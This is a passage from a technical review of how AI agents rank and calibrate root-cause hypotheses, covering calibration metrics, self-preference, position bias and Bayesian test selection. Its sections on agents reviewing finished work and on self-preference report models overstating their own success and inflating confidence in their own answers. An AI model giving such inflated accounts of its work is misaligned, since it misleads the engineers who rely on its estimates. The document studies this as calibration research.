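The fraction in the first formula is the token's probability. The raw penalty ignores how well the other tokens would have fitted, so the two versions can disagree. In this invented example, the vocabulary has three tokens and each hypothesis is one token long:

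| Hypothesis | Logit of its token | Other two logits | Probability | Likelihood penalty | Raw penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 and 1 | 0.72 | 0.33 | −5 |
| B | 3 | 0 and 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 | −3 |

The likelihood penalty puts B first and the raw penalty puts A first.

The researchers scored the hypotheses with seven open models of 1 to 20 billion parameters. For comparison, they showed GPT-5 all 16 hypotheses at once and asked it to rank the five most plausible.

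| Method | True hypothesis first | True hypothesis in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 6% | 31% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 17% | 42% |
| Likelihood penalty, average of seven models | 33% | 62% |
| Raw penalty, average of seven models | 33% | 59% |

The likelihood penalty worked about equally well for every model, ranking the true hypothesis first in 28% to 37% of papers. With the raw penalty, that share ranged from 13.5% for Gemma 2 2B to 53.1% for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study. The researchers caution that 53.1% is the best of 14 combinations, picked out after they saw the results. They suspect that Gemma 2 does badly because its design compresses large logits. The likelihood penalty is probably the better starting point for using token probabilities, since it is hard to know beforehand which models will work well with the raw penalty.

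Rajwal and colleagues also report that GPT-5 ranked the true hypothesis higher in only 37.4% of pairs, which they describe as worse than random. This is misleading because they counted the true hypothesis as last of the 16 whenever it wasn't in GPT-5's top five. Under that rule, picking a top five at random would rank the true hypothesis higher in only 27% of pairs. If the 11 unlisted hypotheses count as tied, GPT-5's figure is about 57%, which is better than chance but below the likelihood penalty's 69% to 74%.

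It is less clear whether token probabilities favour true hypotheses because they are true. Experts wrote the true hypotheses, which may read better than the alternatives, and a method that scores text by its predictability could reward good writing. The success of a one-billion-parameter model makes this more plausible, since it is unlikely to encode more scientific knowledge than a model 20 times its size. Memorisation is a less likely explanation because the Llama models' training data ended in December 2023, before the papers came out.

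The comparison also puts prompting at a disadvantage, because it includes only one prompt and one prompted model, from 2025. In Earth science, GPT-5 ranked the true hypothesis in its top five only 18.5% of the time, below the 31% expected by chance. Something about the wrong hypotheses, or their positions, may have led GPT-5 to favor them. Rajwal and colleagues don't report trying the hypotheses in different orders.

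An agent's developer could use the same method only if the provider reveals the model's logits. The method might also work less well on hypotheses the agent generated itself, because the model already assigns all of them a fairly high probability, but this hasn't been tested.

### Arguments for and against

Many abductive prompts ask for a justification before the rating. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested whether arguments change plausibility ratings. They used 100 everyday questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote one argument for each answer and one against it. People and 17 language models then rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), with no argument, one argument or both.

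One question is about where someone without a car could listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is a bedroom. The argument for this answer is that bedrooms are private, while the argument against it is that many people share theirs. Neither gives the rater any new facts about the person.

The arguments changed the ratings anyway. These are the averages for the OpenAI models on questions about social situations:

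| Arguments shown | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 2.26 | 1.72 |
| For | 4.25 | 3.14 | 1.11 |
| Against | 2.28 | 1.52 | 0.76 |
| Both | 3.38 | 2.42 | 0.96 |

A supporting argument raised the ratings of wrong answers much more than those of correct ones, partly because the correct ones were already near the top of the scale. Correct answers still rated higher on average, but every kind of argument narrowed the gap, which makes it easier for a wrong answer to overtake a correct one. The other models showed the same pattern, and so did people, except that a supporting argument lowered their ratings of correct answers. The researchers suggest that arguing for something obvious may make people doubt it.

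If this carries over to self-ratings, a model that argues for each of its hypotheses and then rates them will overrate the weak ones most. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because GPT-4o wrote all the arguments and most of the raters were other models. A diagnostic agent's justification can also include real evidence, such as a line in a log, which should change the rating. The risk is greatest when the justification only makes the hypothesis sound reasonable. Rating the hypotheses in a separate call, given the cited observations but not the arguments, would avoid this risk.

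Arguing both sides may not solve the problem, since the gap was still narrow when raters saw both arguments. *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version, in which a model that grades the plausibility of events must first make the best case for a higher grade and the best case for a lower one. For "catching a soccer ball with their hands on the soccer field", a goalie is clearly plausible, a referee somewhat plausible, a hockey player somewhat implausible and a ballerina clearly implausible. The best grader was right on only 57% of the somewhat implausible events, and people disagreed most about events near the borderline. These results don't isolate the effect of arguing both ways, but they suggest that ratings are least dependable for close calls, as the leading hypotheses on a diagnostic list often are.

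### Does a model favour its own hypotheses?

If a model overrates all its own hypotheses by the same amount, it still ranks them in the same order. The bias matters when the model compares its hypotheses with someone else's, such as a bug reporter's theory, or when it overrates false hypotheses more than true ones.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave models identical answers to exam questions, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Six open models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, depending on how the researchers asked. For GPT-5.2 the difference was 8 to 22 points. Models gave some wrong answers near-zero confidence when they came from the user but up to 60% when they appeared as the model's own. Such inflation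 would make it harder to tell true hypotheses from false ones, although the researchers didn't test rankings.

The bias seems to depend on whether the answer is presented as the model's own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models were more likely to keep their first answer when they could see it, but not when it was attributed to another model. To reduce the bias, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as user input before asking for its confidence.

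The most direct test on current models found no self-preference. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed 288 changes to machine-learning programs. Those three and two other models predicted how each change would affect the program's score, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real results. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the ideas and each model's general optimism, models rated their own ideas only 0.01 standard deviations higher (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08). The prompt presented each idea as something to assess, which may be why the models showed no self-preference.

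The predictions were also useful for ranking. Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea that Claude Opus 5.5 ranked highest would achieve about 70% of the improvement over an average idea that the best idea would bring. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 62%. All five models underestimated large changes, but this doesn't harm a ranking. However, the models were predicting the results of experiments rather than diagnosing failures, and they saw the exact code change they were judging.

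Research on models judging other kinds of text is less reassuring. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies of self-preference and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured effect to judges being unsure which answer was better, but some of the effect remained. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with people and with unrelated models, and still found self-preference in most pairings of a judge with a related model. Those tests include old models such as GPT-4o-mini.

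In root-cause research, Riddell and colleagues avoided the problem by using a judge that wasn't among the models they tested. Seegers and colleagues used two judges to assess hypotheses that Claude Sonnet 5 had written about the truck failures. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted at least one hypothesis in 9 of the 12 incidents, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 5. One of the two human experts accepted a hypothesis in the same nine incidents as Claude, so Claude may have been right rather than biased towards its own hypotheses.

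### Does the order of the list matter?

Models seem to strongly favor early positions when a list is long. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models choosing from up to 160 candidates mostly picked ones near the front. The pattern remained when the researchers reversed the numbering, so low numbers alone don't explain it. It also appeared on clinical records.

Position bias is smaller with shorter lists. *CCD-Bench* (2025) collected about 37,000 choices among ten options from 17 models. In most groups of options, models favoured the first position, choosing it up to 15.6% of the time when an even spread would give 10%, but the overall effect of position was negligible. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found little position bias in most models, and less than in people.

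A list of three to five root causes is probably short enough to keep the bias small, but in all these studies the researchers supplied the options and controlled their order. When a model writes its own list, it may well start with the cause it would rate highest in any order. A high rating for the first hypothesis could then reflect its merit, its position or both, unless a separate call rates the list in a different order.

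### Self-rated root causes

There is hardly any evidence on whether agents can rank their own root causes correctly. The closest to a direct test comes from Seegers and colleagues, who used a single agent for comparison. Its second hypothesis matched the repaired code more often than its first. In nine incidents, at least one of its three hypotheses pointed to the right part of the code, and in five of those the first was the best match or tied for best. A random order would achieve this in at least three of the nine on average. Matching the code also doesn't prove that the explanation is right.

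In the larger system, a separate model rated the hypotheses, so the results test how well a model judges other agents' hypotheses. One expert accepted at least one hypothesis in nine incidents, and the system had ranked an accepted hypothesis first in seven of them, compared with 4.7 expected from a random order. The stricter expert accepted at least one in four incidents, and the system had ranked an accepted hypothesis first in two of them, no better than random. Across all 36 hypotheses, the correlation between the system's scores and the experts' ratings was only 0.02. The scores may help an engineer choose between hypotheses for one incident, but the engineer can't use them to tell which incident's diagnosis is more trustworthy.

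A proper test would have an agent list and rate several possible root causes for many incidents with known causes. Among the incidents where the true cause was on the list, researchers would count how often it had the highest rating. With three causes on each list, random ratings would put the true cause first a third of the time. Researchers would need about 65 such incidents to reliably tell that apart from a success rate of one half, far more than the 12 in the Volvo study.

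## Can the ratings be read as probabilities?

When acting on a hypothesis has a downside, the size of the ratings matters as well as their order. Suppose the shop can undo a recent code change, but only by taking the checkout offline for an hour. That may be worth doing if a code leak is 90% probable, but not if it is 50% probable. The engineer can base this decision on a rating of 0.9 only if the ratings are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the hypotheses the agent rates 0.9 are true.

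Most calibration studies have models rate their answers to factual questions, or the chance that an agent has completed a task, rather than root causes. A model could be calibrated on those ratings and still overrate the root causes it proposes.

### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the ratings into bins, such as everything between 0.8 and 0.9, and finds the gap in each bin between the average rating and the share of hypotheses that were true. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

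ECE = sum over bins of (share of all ratings in the bin) × |share true − average rating|

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each rating and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the hypothesis was true and 0 if false. A lower score is better. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination as the share of pairs of one true and one false hypothesis in which the true one has the higher rating, with ties counting as half.

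Suppose an engineer reviews an agent's top diagnosis in each of 20 incidents. Five of the ten diagnoses rated 0.9 were right, as were four of the ten rated 0.6.

- **ECE:** The gaps are 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The bins are equally full, so the ECE is 0.30.
- **Brier score:** At 0.9, each right diagnosis adds 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81. At 0.6, each right one adds 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36. The total is 6.90, and dividing by 20 gives 0.345.
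- **AUROC:** Nine right and eleven wrong diagnoses make 99 pairs. The right one has the higher rating in 30 pairs and ties in 49, so the AUROC is (30 + 24.5) / 99, or about 0.55.

These ratings are much too high, and they separate right from wrong diagnoses barely better than chance. The next table shows how two other sets of ratings would score on the same 20 diagnoses.

| Ratings | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
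|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as above | 0.30 | 0.345 | 0.55 |
| 0.45 for every diagnosis | 0 | 0.248 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 for the nine right ones, 0.8 for the eleven wrong ones | 0.49 | 0.357 | 1.00 |

The constant rating is perfectly calibrated because 45% of the diagnoses were right, but it is useless for deciding which diagnoses to trust. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example of a system that guesses at random between two options, always states 50%, and has a perfect ECE. The ratings in the last row have the worst calibration, yet an engineer who noticed the pattern could use them to pick out every right diagnosis.

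The Brier score responds to both qualities. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe a way to split it into three parts, which for the original ratings are

0.345 = 0.100 − 0.0025 + 0.2475

The 0.100 is the average squared calibration gap. The 0.0025 is credit for telling cases apart, and it is tiny because the two groups were right 50% and 40% of the time, close to the overall 45%. The 0.2475 depends only on that overall rate. Nearly all the avoidable error is miscalibration, but even calibrated ratings would give little information about any particular incident.

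ECE is also unreliable with few cases. If a perfectly calibrated agent rates ten diagnoses 0.7, the share that are correct will differ from 0.7 by about 0.11 on average, purely by chance. A study of a dozen incidents, like the one on Volvo's trucks, is therefore far too small to establish calibration. Lin and colleagues add that the choice of bins can change which method appears best.

### Early work on stated confidence

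In 2023, Tian and colleagues compared ways of getting a confidence value from models such as GPT-4. One was to sample ten answers to a question and count how often the most common one came up. Another was simply to ask the model for its best guess and the probability that it was correct. They also tried asking for four guesses, each with a probability, and kept the guess with the highest one. The idea came from psychology, where considering alternatives makes people less overconfident. These are GPT-4's calibration errors:

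| Questions | Repeated sampling | One guess | Four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ (school science) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Asking for four guesses improved calibration considerably on two sets of questions and worsened it slightly on the third. On the two sets where it helped, GPT-4's confidence didn't get any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Perhaps the extra guesses mainly lowered all the ratings, which improves calibration whenever a model is overconfident. Having the model reason in writing first didn't improve calibration.

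A 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues found that most stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, and most were multiples of five. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) reports that the same study found that asking for several guesses reduced calibration error. Jhang also cites another study in which spreading probability over several answers helped on some datasets but worsened a small model's calibration on difficult mathematics.

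All these studies had models rate answers, and those models are now obsolete. The studies give a reason to try asking for several hypotheses with probabilities, but not to expect the probabilities to be calibrated.

### Confidence and difficulty

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called LifeEval to see whether models share this hard-easy effect. Given a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, the model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability, so the researchers could vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question.

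For the one-year range, the 11 models were on average 34.2% confident, and the real probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they were 80.5% confident, and the real probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 points while the real probability rose by 82, so the models adjusted in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have.

The five reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, were much better calibrated than the six ordinary chat models, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 against 0.150. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 53.4% confident on average, and its guesses had a 53.8% chance of being right. For Claude Haiku 3, the figures were 79.8% and 53.0%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the reasoning models are the better guide to current systems.

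LifeEval rates answers whose difficulty is obvious, since a one-year range is clearly harder to hit than a 20-year range. An outage can be hard to diagnose because a service kept no logs or because nobody has listed the true cause, and a model may have no sign of either. If the hard-easy effect carries over to root causes, a rating of 0.8 will be too high for an obscure fault and perhaps too low for a full disk. The engineer then couldn't correct the ratings by subtracting the same amount from each.

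### One estimate or several

Jhang asked models for five estimates of the probability of one claim, rather than for several answers. The model gave each estimate a weight, and the weighted average became its rating. Models rated claims about everyday scenes before and after reading a sentence that should raise or lower the probability. In Jhang's illustration, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but a mention of a water-splashing festival nearby makes that less likely.

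Jhang tested 15 model set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In every one, giving five weighted estimates reduced the share of answers at the extreme ends of the scale, by between 6.5 and 39.1 percentage points. This could matter for an agent that is still gathering evidence, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can change a probability of exactly 0 or 1. An agent that rates the code leak 1.0 and follows that rule could not lower the rating later.

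New information tended to move the weighted average of the five estimates less than it moved a single estimate, with a difference of up to 13.7 points. Using only the estimate with the highest weight preserved more of the movement than averaging did in 14 of the 15 set-ups.

Introducing a sentence of evidence with "Someone said that" instead of presenting it as something learned reduced its effect by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 set-ups. Some reduction is reasonable because hearsay is weaker evidence. But an engineer who pastes in a log line may get a different rating for the same cause than one who writes "a colleague saw this in the log".

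None of this shows which method is better calibrated, because the dataset records only whether each sentence should raise or lower the probability, not what the probability should be. An answer of 100% could therefore be too high or correct.

### Ratings that add up to one

Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out a weakness in the earlier check, which adds up the ratings of competing causes. If the model rates all the candidates in one reply, it can use arithmetic to make the ratings add up to 1. The total is informative only when the model rates each candidate without seeing the others' ratings.

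The researchers compared two ways of assigning confidence to candidate answers on hard factual questions. First, a model listed candidate answers with a confidence for each. The researchers then discarded those confidences and used their own method, which rated the same candidates one at a time. If the ratings added up to more than 1, they divided each rating by the total.

| Model | ECE, rated together | ECE, rated separately and divided | AUROC, together | AUROC, separately |
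|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.338 | 0.213 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.535 | 0.208 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Rating answers separately gave much better calibration than rating them together, but the two methods were about equally good at picking out the right answers. So rating a list together may be good enough for ordering root causes, while separate ratings may be worth the extra calls when the ratings will be used as probabilities. Their error of 0.21 is still large, though, and the ratings were of answers rather than root causes.

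Requiring the ratings to sum to 1 doesn't make them calibrated, because the requirement doesn't depend on how often the rated causes turn out to be correct. An agent that rates a code leak 0.7, a slow provider 0.2 and a surge 0.1 meets the requirement, and so does an agent that rates them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7.

Requiring the ratings to add up to 1 guarantees overconfidence when the list of causes is incomplete. Suppose an agent always divides a total of 1 among three named causes, but the true cause is among them in only 70% of incidents. Its ratings for those causes are then too high by a total of 0.30 on average, however it divides them. It could avoid this by giving "something else" an average rating of 0.30, if the format includes that option.

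### Four diagnoses with probabilities

*DDx-TRACE* (2026), a test of diagnosis from scans of the brain and nervous system, comes closer to an abductive prompt because the models rate possible causes and gather their own evidence. The main results cover 191 cases and 13 models that can read images.

Each case starts with only the patient's history. The model requests one scan at a time in its own words, without knowing which are available, and receives the images if the case includes them. After every turn it lists four diagnoses with probabilities that must add up to 1. When it stops, the last list is its final answer.

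A second model, working from criteria that doctors had checked, sorts the listed diagnoses into exact matches, acceptable alternatives and unmatched ones. The confidence score is then

score = probability on exact matches + probability on acceptable alternatives − probability on unmatched diagnoses

Because the probabilities add up to 1, this equals 1 minus twice the probability on unmatched diagnoses. The published scores can therefore be converted into something easier to interpret:

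| Model | Confidence score | Probability on unmatched diagnoses | Mark for top diagnosis (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.531 | 23% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.504 | 25% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.183 | 41% | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.122 | 44% | 0.42 |
| Average of all 13 | −0.051 | 53% | 0.30 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | −0.631 | 82% | 0.08 |

The probabilities in each list added up to 1, but on average the models put more than half of their final probability on diagnoses that didn't even count as acceptable alternatives. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 put over 40% on such diagnoses.

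The score measures where a model puts its probability, not whether its ratings are calibrated. A model that put all its probability on an acceptable but wrong alternative would get a perfect 1. A model that always gave 0.5 to the right diagnosis and 0.5 to an unmatched one would get 0, even though exactly half of the diagnoses it rated 0.5 would be correct. The researchers also plot each model's highest probability against the mark for its top diagnosis. That mark gives partial credit, so even a perfect match on the plot wouldn't mean that 70% of the diagnoses rated 0.7 were correct.

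Models also sometimes gave good diagnoses without having seen the evidence for them. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate of reaching a sufficiently correct diagnosis after seeing every essential scan, at only 30.9% of cases. In one case, GPT-5.4 Mini got full marks for naming a rare spinal malformation, although it had not seen the relevant MRI scans.

Much of the difficulty in *DDx-TRACE* was in reading the images. When five of the models also received the experts' written findings, their average mark for the top diagnosis rose from 0.39 to 0.58. An agent diagnosing a software outage mostly reads text, so it might do better.

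The other feature is the choice of cases, 91% of which doctors classed as rare or extremely rare. A model whose probabilities were right for ordinary patients would favour common diseases, so it would look overconfident on these cases. The same would happen to an agent tested only on a company's most memorable outages. Calibration depends on the mix of cases, so an engineer should measure it on incidents like the ones the agent will handle.

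### Agents reviewing finished work

The clearest evidence that agents are overconfident comes from their estimates of whether a task succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then read each finished change and estimated the probability that it worked. It could explore the code but not run the tests.

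The researchers also tried an adversarial review, in which the prompt told the reviewer to look for bugs and gaps before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted, adversarial review | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| ECE, ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE, adversarial review | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
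| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, adversarial review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

In the ordinary review, all three models predicted success rates at least twice their actual rates, and their estimates barely separated working changes from broken ones.

Seeing a plausible solution may have been one reason the estimates were too high. In one task, an agent that looked only at the code and the request estimated a 45% chance of success, because the solution needed a setting name that would be hard to find. After another agent had written a sensible-looking change, the reviewer gave it an 82% chance, but the change failed. Across all three models, estimates made before an attempt were slightly better at separating successes from failures than those made after it, although the differences could be due to chance.

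The adversarial prompt helped in some cases by making the reviewer look further. One change, which also failed, added a missing book identifier to the list of fields that a library website retrieves. The ordinary reviewer found this reasonable and rated it 85%. The adversarial reviewer noticed that a later step would leave the new field out of the response, and rated it 25%.

But the adversarial prompt may just make a model more pessimistic. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 11 points for changes that worked and 12 for those that failed, so the better calibration came from a general reduction. Gemini lowered its estimates by 18 points for failed changes and 5 for successful ones, and Claude by 16 and 8. The larger reductions for failed changes suggest that these two models found real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant. The adversarial review also cost more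 than twice as much, at $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

Always predicting each model's overall success rate would have been more accurate than using the estimates from its adversarial review. For GPT-5.2-Codex, always predicting 35% would have produced a Brier score of 0.23, better than the review's 0.31. For Claude, always predicting 27% would have scored 0.20 instead of 0.26, and for Gemini the gap is much wider.

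Asking several models doesn't necessarily help. Before any work began, the three models agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the adversarial prompt, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. A system that becomes more confident when agents agree could therefore become more confident in a shared mistake.

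Kaddour and colleagues had agents rate task success. A change can fail even when the diagnosis is right, because the fix may be badly written or break something else, so their percentages don't carry over to root causes. The general problem probably does, because a reviewer of root causes also reads a coherent account by a similar model and usually can't run the decisive test.

Adversarial review is also easy to add to an abductive prompt, for instance by asking a separate agent to find, for each hypothesis, an observation it fails to explain. The reviewer should have to cite evidence, because arguments without new facts also lowered the ratings of correct answers in Palta and colleagues' experiment.

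Newer models may be better calibrated. In the rheumatology study, nearly all of GPT-6 Sol's most confident answers were correct, but it chose from a supplied list and didn't have to judge a diagnosis of its own.

### Tools and growing context

An agent's confidence also depends on which tools it uses. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared web search, which returns text of varying quality, with a code interpreter, which runs a program and returns the result. They measured how confident a small model was in its answers to questions it got wrong in every set-up.

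| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Web search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Web search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident in them. A search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, while a program can crash or produce an impossible number. Reading logs is like searching, and restarting a service to see whether the fault returns is like running code. An agent that only reads logs might therefore become more confident in a wrong cause.

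That is still a guess, because Xuan and colleagues had the model rate answers and used a different kind of question for each tool. The model, Qwen2.5-3B, is also old and very small. It solved fewer of the mathematics problems when prompted to use code, so its lower confidence may partly reflect programs that didn't work. Even that lower confidence, 87%, is far too high for wrong answers.

Findings on longer investigations conflict. Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates of the chance of success while the agents were still working. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. Each model's estimates fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. The drop reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.32 to 0.19, but its estimates were no better at distinguishing successful runs from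 failed ones.

Other researchers found overconfidence late in a run. When Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, it appeared only at later steps, and averaging over the whole run hid it. A survey by Oh and colleagues, which Matsnev (2026) cites in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, also reports that stated confidence becomes inflated and less reliable as the context grows. These studies use different tasks and ask for confidence in different ways, so it is hard to predict which way a diagnostic agent's ratings would drift. It seems safest to measure calibration at the point in the investigation where the engineer will use the rating.

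In Matsnev's own experiments, agents shopped online, did household tasks in a text simulation and used copies of real websites. At each step, the agent stated its confidence in the action it had just chosen. GPT-5.1's confidence was too high on every set of tasks, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66. Part of this gap may exist because the agent rated whether an action would bring it closer to the goal, while Matsnev scored the rating as the probability of completing the whole task. A sensible action can deserve a high rating even when the agent is going to fail the task.

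The last confidence value was still useful for ranking on two of the three standard task sets. With Matsnev's simplest prompt, the AUROC was 0.86 for the shopping tasks and 0.85 for the household tasks, but 0.42, worse than chance, for the website tasks.

Multiplying the stated confidences from every step gave an even higher AUROC on the household tasks, 0.91. But multiplying random numbers instead gave 0.92. Failed attempts took more steps, so the product mostly measured length. Lin and colleagues similarly found that agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

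Multiplying the ratings of individual steps can give the wrong probability for the whole, even when each rating is calibrated. In Lin and colleagues' example, an agent has to complete two steps that each succeed half the time, so the calibrated ratings are 0.5 and their product is 0.25. But if one coin toss decides both steps, the chance that both succeed is 0.5 when they both need heads, and zero when one needs heads and the other tails. An agent that rates each link between a root cause and its symptoms faces the same problem. If the link from a code change to unclosed connections and the link from unclosed connections to timeouts both rely on one misread log line, they will be wrong together, and the product of their ratings won't be the probability that the whole explanation is true.

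## Do agents revise their hypotheses and look for the right evidence?

When an agent runs a test, it should update its rating of each hypothesis according to how probable the result was under that hypothesis. In the checkout case, the posteriors before any test were 0.25 for a code leak, 0.51 for a slow payment provider, 0.11 for a traffic surge and 0.13 for something else.

Suppose the engineer now measures how long the payment provider takes to reply. The test is imperfect because the provider may have recovered since the failure. Assume the reading is "high" with probability 0.9 if a slow provider caused the failure and 0.1 if anything else did (these numbers are also invented). The old posteriors become the priors. To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply each prior by the probability of the reading given that cause, then divide by the sum of the products. If the reading is normal, the products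 sum to 0.494, so the probability of a leak rises from 0.254 to 0.254 × 0.9 / 0.494, or 0.46.

| Hypothesis | Before the test | After a normal reading | After a high reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: code leak | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| H2: slow payment provider | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| H3: traffic surge | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| H0: something else | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

A normal reading nearly doubles the leak's probability, even though the engineer has learned nothing new about the code. The leak, the surge and "something else" all rise in the same proportion because a normal reading is equally likely under each. The leak should now rank first, with a probability slightly below 0.5. An agent that went from "slow provider, 0.9" to "code leak, 0.9" would have responded to the evidence but put too much confidence in the leak.

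Under Bayes' rule, the final probabilities don't depend on the order in which results arrive, and a second copy of a result doesn't change them. If an agent counted the same normal reading as two independent tests, it would lower the probability that the slow provider is the cause from 0.10 to 0.01.

### Choosing the next test

Expected information gain measures how much a test is worth before anyone runs it. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

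entropy = −(sum over hypotheses of p × log₂ p)

Two equally probable causes have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain cause has an entropy of 0. The four checkout probabilities start at 1.73 bits. A high reading would reduce this to 0.60, while a normal reading would raise it to 1.81 because it makes the leading cause less probable without producing a clear new leader. The two readings are almost equally probable (0.51 and 0.49), so the average entropy afterwards is 1.20 bits, and the expected gain is 1.73 − 1.20 = 0.53 bits.

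The table compares this test with three others. The first three tests in the table are equally accurate, and each gives a positive result with probability 0.9 if its target is the cause and 0.1 otherwise.

| Test | Chance of a positive result | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Is the provider slow to reply? | 0.51 | 0.53 bits |
| Do finished requests still hold connections? (leak) | 0.30 | 0.42 bits |
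| Are customer numbers unusually high? (surge) | 0.19 | 0.23 bits |
| Are there more timeouts in the log? | The same under every hypothesis | 0 |

When tests are equally accurate, the most informative is the one whose result is hardest to predict. If the provider already had a 0.95 probability of being the cause, measuring its delay would yield only 0.12 bits of information on average.

Engineers have automated the choice of what to measure next for decades. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes a program for troubleshooting electronic circuits that chooses the measurement with the lowest expected entropy afterward. The program takes its likelihoods from a model of the circuit. A measured value has a likelihood of 1 under a hypothesis that predicts it and 0 under one that predicts a different value. If a hypothesis predicts no value, every possible value is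 equally likely. The program looks only one measurement ahead, because working out the best whole sequence would take too long.

The main example is a circuit with three multipliers feeding two adders. Each part has a 1% chance of being faulty, and both outputs should be 12. The first output reads 10, so the most likely faulty parts are the first adder and the two multipliers that feed it, at 32% each. The second output reads 12, which makes a fault in the multiplier that feeds both adders unlikely and raises the first adder and the other multiplier to 48% each. The program then measures the point between those two, finds the correct value, and assigns a 94% probability to the hypothesis that only the first adder is faulty.

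At this stage the best remaining measurement is expected to give only about 0.14 bits of information. It shows that the shared multiplier is producing 4 instead of 6, which rules out the 94% hypothesis. A second fault, in the other adder, had hidden the error at the second output. One more measurement raises the probability of this pair of faults to 97%. The earlier 94% was reasonable because the real fault was unusual, and the program could drop its leading hypothesis because it had kept the alternatives and their probabilities.

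The method assumes that parts fail independently, that all measurements are equally easy to make and that measuring doesn't disturb the device. Restarting a database violates the last assumption, and searching logs is far easier than taking a service offline. A language-model agent also has no circuit model to supply likelihoods, so it must estimate them itself. Poor estimates can make a useless test look valuable. The agent can still apply the idea roughly, as the invented prompt does when it asks for the result expected under each leading hypothesis.

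### Evidence that arrives in instalments

*AbductionBench* includes a test of revision based on AthenaBench, a set of cybersecurity cases in which the model must name the group behind an attack. Each case has 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, including the group's motives, its techniques and past incidents. The researchers revealed this evidence over four to six turns, and after each turn the model named one group, with all the earlier evidence and answers still in view. The model couldn't request evidence, so the test measures revision separately from the search for evidence.

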